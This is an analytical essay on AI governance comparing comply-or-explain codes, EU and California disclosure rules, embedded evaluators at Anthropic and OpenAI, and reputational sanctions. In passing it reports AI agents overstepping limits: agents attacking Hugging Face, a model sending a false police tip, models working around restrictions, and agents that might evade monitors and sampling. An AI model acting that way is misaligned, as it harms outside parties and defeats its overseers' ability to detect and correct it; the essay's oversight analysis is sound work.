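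The rule can account for this, because H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If there is a 50% chance that a foreign model would do the same damage anyway, a refusal prevents only half of the $5 trillion, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. The agency should still refuse every model that the test flags. If the chance is 90%, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the agency should approve even the flagged models unless an international agreement holds back the foreign ones too.

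## Comply or explain as a middle course

An agency that can't tell whether a model's chance of being dangerous is 0.1% or 10% will struggle to use a veto well. It doesn't need to know this to enforce a plain duty to publish, but such a duty lets a company choose what to talk about. Since 1993, companies listed in Britain have worked under a compromise known as comply or explain, which requires them to follow a stated standard or say publicly that they don't and why.

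Comply or explain is stricter than plain disclosure because it includes a standard. In the invented case, a company with only a duty to publish could describe its tests without mentioning that outside testers had the model for just three days. If a standard called for ten days, the company would have to disclose the difference and give a reason. Comply or explain is looser than a mandate because a company may lawfully depart from the standard if it says so and gives reasons. Philp would call this accountability because the company has to explain itself.

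### The Cadbury code

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury. They were worried about low confidence in company accounts, and several large companies had failed unexpectedly. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) wrote a code of best practice for boards and recommended that every listed company state whether it complied, and identify and give reasons for any departures. The Stock Exchange planned to make this statement a condition of listing, which would let it publicly censure a company that ignored the duty. Auditors would check the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively.

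The committee preferred a voluntary code because it expected boards to follow the letter of a statute but not its spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support the code.

Later committees wanted fuller explanations. Board Agenda traces the wording from "reasons" in 1992 to "explain and justify" in 1995 and a company's "special circumstances" in 1998. The code has changed several times, but the UK Listing Rules still require companies to disclose departures from it and give reasons, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* explains.

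### How British companies used the choice

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examined the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 for compliance with eight provisions, such as having a senior independent director and limiting executives' notice periods to a year. Average compliance rose from 77% to 91%, which is impressive for a voluntary code, though some companies might have made the changes anyway.

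The explanations were much worse. Companies departed from the code 1,576 times, counting each provision and each year separately, and in 17% of cases they gave no explanation. In most other cases they gave a general statement that could have come from any company. In 1999, for example, Reuters had no senior independent director because its board considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". A year earlier, BBA had given a better reason for the same departure. Three of its non-executive directors had joined within the past twelve months, and it wanted to give the board time to settle before making the appointment. For most provisions, only about a fifth of departures came with specific, checkable reasons like BBA's. In the journal version of the study, Arcot and colleagues (2010) also discuss problems with monitoring and enforcement.

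Shareholders were responsible for enforcement, but they seem to have paid little attention to the reasons companies gave. Companies tended to repeat the same explanation every year until they suddenly complied. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, with poor explanations or none, and shareholders apparently didn't object while business was good. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its history. Shareholders pressed it into appointing non-executive directors only after that warning.

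MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, studied companies in the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies, with an established record of departing from the code. They found a "prima facie link" between a company's share price performance and investors' tolerance of its departures. Investors appeared to judge departures by the share price instead of doing the harder work of comparing the company's alternative with the code. MacNeil and Li concluded that people had overstated the benefits of a flexible, self-regulatory code, and that the code could become part of ordinary company law.

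After adjusting for company size and valuation, Arcot and colleagues report that shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for departing returned over 12% a year more than shares in companies that departed with general reasons or none. They did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, few investors seem to have traded on the quality of explanations. If many had, they would have bid up the first group's shares and closed much of the gap.

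More recently, companies have seemed reluctant to admit departures. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), 25 of 100 randomly selected companies disclosed a departure, down from 73 in the 2022 review. This is not necessarily an improvement. The FRC (2026) acknowledges that companies, investors and their advisers have come to regard departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from at least one provision.

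The number of companies disclosing a departure from the code rose to 39 in the latest review, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). That was the first review under a new version of the code, so the rise may partly reflect the new rules. Some companies explained the risks of their approach and what they had done about them, but the FRC still found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

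### What comply or explain depends on

The British code probably raised compliance by making departures uncomfortable, since few people seem to have weighed the reasons given for them. Explanations are useful only if the standard is good and a reader can judge the reasons for departing from it and act on bad ones.

A standard also has to be precise enough that people can tell when a company departs from it. They can do this with a rule that gives testers ten days, but hardly with general advice to manage risks well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares four AI standards, which range from highly prescriptive to highly abstract. One of them, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, is entirely voluntary.

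Precise rules for AI may go out of date quickly. Comply or explain works better than a mandate when this happens, because a company can say that a test no longer measures anything useful and describe what it did instead. If several companies make the same complaint about a provision, whoever maintains the standard has good reason to revise it.

Departures can also show which provisions should become compulsory. Arcot and colleagues compare how often companies gave specific reasons for departing from a provision with how often they gave none. They argue that the flexibility was worth little where companies more often gave none. They suggest that making two such provisions on non-executive directors compulsory would sacrifice little, since at least 95% of companies already complied. A legislature that begins with disclosure because it does not yet know what to require could use the same test,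 but there are so few frontier developers that it would have to read each explanation instead of counting them.

Shareholders would be poor judges of an AI company's explanations. Even though they lose money when a board runs a company badly, they seem to have judged boards' explanations largely by the share price. If an AI company cuts a safety test short to launch before a rival, its value may rise, and most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares in it. Independent researchers are better placed to judge the technical reasons, but they may not have access to confidential results and can't make the company do anything.

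A regulator could have both the access and the power. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, notes that no British regulator was responsible for assessing companies' statements, and considers whether a regulator should decide if an explanation is adequate. The case for this is stronger in AI because the people at risk, unlike shareholders, have no vote at the company's annual meeting.

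### The option not to sign the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, offers developers a similar choice. Independent experts drafted it to help companies meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

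Meta declined to sign the code of practice, objecting to legal uncertainties and to measures that it said went beyond the AI Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also names Chinese AI companies among the notable non-signatories.

A developer that does not sign the code must tell the AI Office what it is doing instead and explain how this satisfies the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns that developers that do not sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about their methods.

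The EU code differs from strict comply or explain because a developer that rejects it must still obey the Act. The developer has to meet the same legal duties in another way and persuade officials that it has done so, whereas a British company can lawfully reject a provision just by saying that it does not suit the company. The developer also owes its explanation to the AI Office, not to the public.

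Signing the code also leaves open whether a company complies with the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes signatories as gaining a presumption that they conform to the Act, but the law firm Covington's *AI Office publishes final version of the code of practice* (2025) explains that following the code is a way to demonstrate compliance and creates no such presumption.

The EU arrangement still subjects explanations to better scrutiny than the British one does. The AI Office can ask for the evidence behind an explanation, and the Commission can fine a developer that falls short of the Act. The AI Office's few specialists will have to look closely at signatories as well. The code requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate their models, at least where they can find qualified assessors. If a signatory reports that it found none, somebody needs to check whether it searched properly.

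### Recognised standards in SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This is a disclosure duty rather than comply or explain, because the law does not name a standard or require the developer to list the parts it rejects. A developer could write that its framework "draws on" NIST's work without saying which parts it ignored. The Attorney General can enforce the framework, but can't penalise a developer for having weak reasons to ignore a standard.

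SB 53 comes closer to comply or explain when a developer materially changes its framework, because the developer must then publish its reasons. Readers can compare the new framework with the developer's earlier promises, but the developer doesn't need any official to accept its reasons. To apply comply or explain to an outside standard, the legislature would have to choose the standard and require developers to identify and justify each departure from it.

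| | UK Corporate Governance Code | EU code, for developers that do not sign | SB 53 on recognised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The code's provisions | The code's measures, as a comparison | The developer chooses |
| Freedom to depart | Yes, with public reasons | From the code, but not from the Act | No named standard to depart from |
| Who receives the explanation | Shareholders and the public | The AI Office | The public |
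| Who can act on a poor explanation | Shareholders | The Commission, if the developer falls short of the Act | No official, unless the developer also breaks another duty |

### An adequate and an inadequate explanation

Suppose a standard says that an independent team should spend ten working days trying to get past a model's refusals before its release. The company in the invented case has allowed only three. It might publish this explanation:

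> We tested the model extensively with leading outside experts and are confident that our safeguards are appropriate.

A reader could not tell from this that the company had departed from the standard, let alone why. The FRC recommends that companies give the background to a departure, make a convincing case for the alternative, describe the risks and what they are doing about them, and say whether and when they intend to comply. They should also write in plain, persuasive language. A better explanation might read:

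> We have not followed provision 4, which calls for ten working days of independent testing before release. Our outside team had to stop after three days, and the two other qualified teams we approached are busy until 2 March. The testers got past the model's refusals twice in 600 attempts. We have fixed both weaknesses, but a full test may find more. Until it is complete, we will supply the model only to twelve vetted laboratories. Testing will resume on 2 March, and we will publish the results by 27 March.

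Officials could check this by calling the testers and asking for the list of laboratories. The limited release also addresses the danger that the missing seven days of testing might have revealed, because far fewer people could exploit a weakness the testers did not find.

An explanation can be specific and still give a bad reason. The company might truthfully have written that it stopped after three days because a rival was about to launch. Arcot and colleagues might have classed that as specific, since they looked for checkable circumstances and did not judge whether the reasons made business sense. A shareholder might find it persuasive, but it gives people outside the company no reason to accept a greater risk of attack.

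Under the British rule, the company could launch the model whichever explanation it published. In the EU, the vague explanation would give the AI Office a reason to demand the test records.

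## How overseers learn of problems: inspections and alarms

A company that admits, even vaguely, that it shortened a safety test gives officials a reason to ask questions. If it falsely claimed to have run the full test, officials would have no obvious reason to demand the records, and would learn the truth only by checking for themselves or hearing it from someone who knew.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

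*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) responded to the charge that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. It compared overseers who check for themselves to a police patrol, and those who rely on complaints to a fire alarm. On a patrol, a committee examines a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. Under an alarm system, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

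McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms to patrols, and that this looks like neglect to anyone who counts only patrols. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on conduct that turns out to be lawful. They also examine only a sample, so they can easily miss the violations that voters mind most. With alarms, complainants do most of the searching at their own expense, and legislators earn gratitude when they fix the problem.

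The Federalist Society, an American legal association, writes that legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction between inspections and alarms. In practice, Congress uses both. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often in response to a dissatisfied group.

Later critics objected that alarms reveal only harms that somebody can see and has a reason to report. A farmer will notice and complain if an agency cuts his subsidy, but nobody outside an AI company notices when its staff skip a check on an unreleased model. Alarms can also be false, since a rival or a campaign group may exaggerate a danger, and officials who know less than the company may struggle to tell. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, returned to the distinction between inspections and alarms because scholars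 still disagreed about whether legislators can control experts who might mislead them.

The case for alarms is weaker for frontier AI than it was for Congress, because there are so few developers that a government could afford to inspect them all. But so much happens inside each one that inspections would be difficult.

### Who sounds the alarm

| Mechanism | Kind | Who starts it | What it tends to miss |
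|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Alarm | The company | Incidents that the company has not noticed or that the law does not count |
| Whistleblower complaint | Alarm | An employee | Dangers that staff do not know about or are afraid to report |
| Public complaint or investigation | Alarm | Victims, researchers, campaign groups | Anything that leaves no trace outside the company |
| Government testing | Patrol | A body such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute | Models it does not receive and dangers it does not test for |
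| Embedded evaluation | Patrol | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Systems and staff that the company puts off limits |

An incident report is an unusual alarm because the developer has to raise it about itself, and doing so may give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind people with a grievance, who want officials to hear about it. California's 15-day deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

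California narrows these reports further by defining an incident to leave out a loss of control that injures nobody. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury if it materially raises catastrophic risk, but *The Conscience Fallacy* points out that the law leaves out deception in a test designed to provoke it.

Employees can see a danger before it hurts anyone, so they are well placed to raise the alarm early. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or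 address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on general employment law.

Staff may also doubt that any legal protection would help them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, says that one of the three had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this, and one says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before they talk to an evaluator.

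People outside the companies raised several of the alarms of 2026. Koch writes that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Outsiders learned of those incidents because the agents had reached other people's computers. An agent that corrupted the training of OpenAI's next model would leave traces only on OpenAI's own computers.

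### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police had received the tip, so in principle they could have raised the alarm in July, but they probably had no way to know that an AI model had sent it. Anthropic had records of its model's actions, but somebody had to look through them. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have made anyone look sooner, and California's deadline probably did not apply, because the tip injured nobody.

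On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered this and other actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but once it knew of the problem, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations without waiting for a penalty. Finding the problem had taken two months. That delay did little harm when the result was a piece of spam, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only two and a half days.

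### METR's access at Anthropic

Inspectors don't have to wait for the company to notice a problem. But most inspections of frontier developers need the company's permission. The main exception is the European Commission's power to demand access to a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let the evaluators use its most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers.

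Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. Testing the model alone cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.

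In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

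METR's first large report from inside a company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much those redactions can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of the models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

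METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but must trust METR's interpretation of it.

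The evaluators also found a discrepancy that no outsider could have noticed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the public statement was not false, a duty to avoid false statements might never have exposed the difference.

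Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The November report partly answers the doubt about METR's independence, since METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic and disclosed the redactions. It doesn't answer the objection about authority, because METR can only publish and persuade, while a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can give the bank orders.

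Reviewers can sometimes persuade a company to make changes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public version. It said it would publish a further review if the revision materially changed its opinions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

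| Assessor | What it may examine | What it may publish | What OpenAI may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, to learn whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Records and intermediate versions of the model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its own findings | Confidential information |
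| Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor and correct training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

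The terms are still better than OpenAI's old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who needed its written approval before they published. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's new right to explain its limits in public essential to the arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, but says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

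Conversations with staff are the most restricted part of Apollo's assessment. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach the assessors, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

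Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

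Von Arx's objection is serious because inspections depend on alarms too. Six evaluators inside a company of thousands need someone to tell them where to look. An employee who would never write to the Attorney General might mention a worry to an evaluator over lunch, but probably not if a company representative has to be included in the conversation.

Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said since 2024 that this committee can delay a model's release, so people with the power to act on the findings will read them. Transluce's published terms do not require the committee or the company to act. In Bovens's terms, the assessors help a forum question the company, but the forum that sees the whole report is part of OpenAI's structure.

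### Three hard cases

Victims of a first, irreversible catastrophe can raise the alarm only once the harm has begun, so useful warnings have to come from inside. These warnings prevent a disaster only if they leave enough time and reach someone who can stop the launch. In the invented case, the safety staff who expect the refusals to fail could complain to California's Attorney General before the launch, but he has no power to block it. An embedded evaluator could read the same test results and warn the public, but the rival is three weeks away and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

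**Risky internal use.** People outside a company can rarely raise the alarm about risky internal use, so inspections are most valuable here. It is therefore a serious weakness that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to what is needed, but inspectors mostly find what they look for, and METR's staff were there to measure the speed of research. They were on site from 12 August, and nothing suggests that they were looking for stray messages to the police.

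An alarm system can miss a slow accumulation of minor incidents, even when people notice some of them, because each may be too small to count under the law or for a journalist to pursue. For example, by mid-October, incidents involving agents that ignored their instructions had been surfacing every week or two since late August, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). Inspections are better at detecting such a trend, because an evaluator who reads a random sample of records can estimate how often something happens.

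Sampling is much less effective at catching rare events. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and an evaluator reads the records of 1,000, chosen at random. If agents break out of their restrictions in one task in 1,000, the evaluator has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. If only ten of the million tasks go wrong, the chance of seeing one in a month is about 1%. The evaluator would have to read about 67,000 of that month's records to have a 50% chance of finding one.

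Those ten tasks might include the one that matters most. Evaluators can improve their odds by screening the records with AI models or by starting with tasks that the company's monitors flagged, though an agent that has learned to evade the monitors could escape both methods. A tip from an employee who knows which experiment went wrong would spare evaluators most of the search.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well the legal alarms are working. California had published no count of incident reports or whistleblower complaints by early December 2026. SB 53 exempts the individual reports from public records requests, but requires the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape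 California's system for years.

The first incident counts will be hard to interpret. A company that reports twenty incidents may have more dangerous models than one that reports two, or it may only have looked harder. Officials could distinguish between these explanations by having evaluators check a sample of each company's records for unreported incidents.

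## Reputation, investors and employees as informal sanctions

The incident summaries California will publish from 2027 will be anonymised, so customers can't use them to avoid a careless company, but developers do put their names on their own safety reports. Supporters of disclosure hope a bad report will hurt a company even if no official acts on it, because customers and investors may take their money elsewhere and staff may resign. Bovens would count these losses as consequences, but they prevent harm only if they change what the company does.

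### From disclosure to changed conduct

For publication to make a company more careful, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Information about the company's conduct appears.
2. Somebody understands it.
3. That person cares about it and can act on it.
4. The act costs the company something.
5. The company changes the conduct in question, and not something easier.

In the invented case, the company publishes the novices' results on the morning of the launch. Biologists understand the results and are alarmed, but few biologists are large customers. A bank that uses the model to write software may read that nineteen of forty novices succeeded and still renew its contract, because an attack would probably harm someone else. The chain then breaks at the third step. Even if enough customers left, it could break at the fifth, because the company might respond by publishing less next time.

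If each step in a five-step chain has an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five happen only about a third of the time.

### Toxic emissions

A US law of 1986 requires manufacturers with more than ten employees to report their releases of about 650 toxic substances. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which first appeared on 19 June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day, and that newspapers were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

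*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, casts doubt on the last two steps of the chain that these results seem to cover. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so anything else that moved oil shares that day could look like a reaction to the inventory. Once the study corrects for this, the fall in refiners' share prices is no longer statistically significant. Refineries did become much cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants. If the inventory helped, it was most probably because state and local governments used it.

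Neighbours reacted less than one might expect, given that the pollution figures were free and the Philadelphia Inquirer named Pennsylvania's important polluters the day after they came out. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2003), in *Information Regulation*, examined 40,863 home sales around Philadelphia in the year before and the year after the first figures appeared. House prices fell near some sources of pollution, which suggests that buyers had underestimated the danger. But buyers did not react to sources more than a mile away, or to those very close by, perhaps because they already knew about the nearest ones.

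### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants' hygiene on cards that most of them soon had to display in the window. A diner could understand the card at a glance and eat somewhere else. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

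Higher scores might only have meant that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%. Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world later adopted similar grades, and supporters often cited this result.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the fall in illness probably had another cause. Before the cards appeared, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when grading began. Between 1997 and 1999, the salmonella rate fell from 20.0 to 11.8 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When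 Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found much the same apparent effect, although most of those counties had not introduced grades.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They still found a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the rules would have had to help Orange County about as much as Los Angeles.

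Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners understood the grades and that a bad grade reduced a restaurant's revenue. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is weaker than it looked, because without the hospital data it is hard to rule out that scores rose because inspectors were lenient. More recently, San Francisco and the review site Yelp tested online hygiene warnings. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a warning made a restaurant less likely to receive a second one, although this result also relies on inspectors' scores.

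AI safety has nothing as simple as the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. A diner who ignores a C grade may fall ill, while most users of an AI model would suffer no more than anyone else if it helped a stranger make a weapon.

### Google and the missing safety report

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much public criticism can influence a developer. The company had promised in Seoul to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly, but on 25 March 2025 it released the model without a model card, the document in which it usually describes its safety tests. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

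A short model card appeared 22 days after the release. One governance expert told Fortune that the card's information about safety tests was "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. Google said in the document that outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

Google explained the delay by saying that the release was "experimental". TIME noted that the company had already given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google's explanation was a way to satisfy critics at the fifth step without changing anything, because a company that decides what counts as a release also decides when its report is due.

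The sixty British parliamentarians who wrote to Google that August asked it to close this gap. They wanted it to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a timetable for its reports, and name its testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google had earlier failed to answer a question about government testing, but it then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and several outside companies. It had given the institute access only after the release, so the criticism led Google to disclose government testing that came too late to influence the launch.

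Google's reporting has improved since then. It published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, early enough for The Stack to link to it when covering the launch. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Gemini 4 Argon went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, and the long report is dated the same month. The partners therefore had the model about two weeks before that post, though the parliamentarians' definition of deployment would not have covered such a limited release.

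Criticism may have contributed to this improvement, but the law was also changing. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. As with the refineries, it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of regulation. Fuller reports also don't show that Google now tests its models more carefully or would delay a launch over a bad result.

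The pressure was also selective. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the accompanying report. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, the activist group behind the letter, said the group had concentrated on Google because the company's AI laboratory is in London.

### A public ranking

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a hygiene grade for AI developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, publishes the index twice a year and says it wants to create reputational pressure. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

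| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one improved and four got worse. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. These are the four highest-ranked companies, so a company can weaken or drop one of its most important promises and still rank near the top. A customer who wants a company graded above C+ cannot find one, whereas a diner in Los Angeles could usually find a restaurant with an A.

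In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half of them had answered it. But he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Four companies did not answer, and the three of them that received an F seem to have preferred a bad grade to cooperating.

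Companies can also dispute the grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises models with published weights, whose users can add their own safety controls. Axios noted that several panel members are prominent critics of advanced AI. The index relies mainly on what companies publish and the answers they choose to give, unlike a restaurant's grade, which comes from a public inspector who has seen the kitchen.

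### Investors

Investors could punish a company much harder than current fines do. *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure* found that negative environmental news reduced companies' stock-market value by 1.2% on average. For the $100 billion company in the earlier example, that would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the largest fine SB 53 allows for one violation. Its managers would pay for the $300 million precaution if they expected such a loss whenever they skipped it.

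Investors sell shares because they expect lower profits, and leaving out a precaution can raise profits. Part of the average fall in share price after bad news may also reflect fines and lawsuits that investors expect, in which case the informal sanction depends on formal ones. A fall in the share price, like damages, is limited by what the company is worth. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy has much more reason to worry about a trillion-dollar disaster than a fund with most of its money in two AI companies, because the disaster would also hurt the pension fund's other investments.

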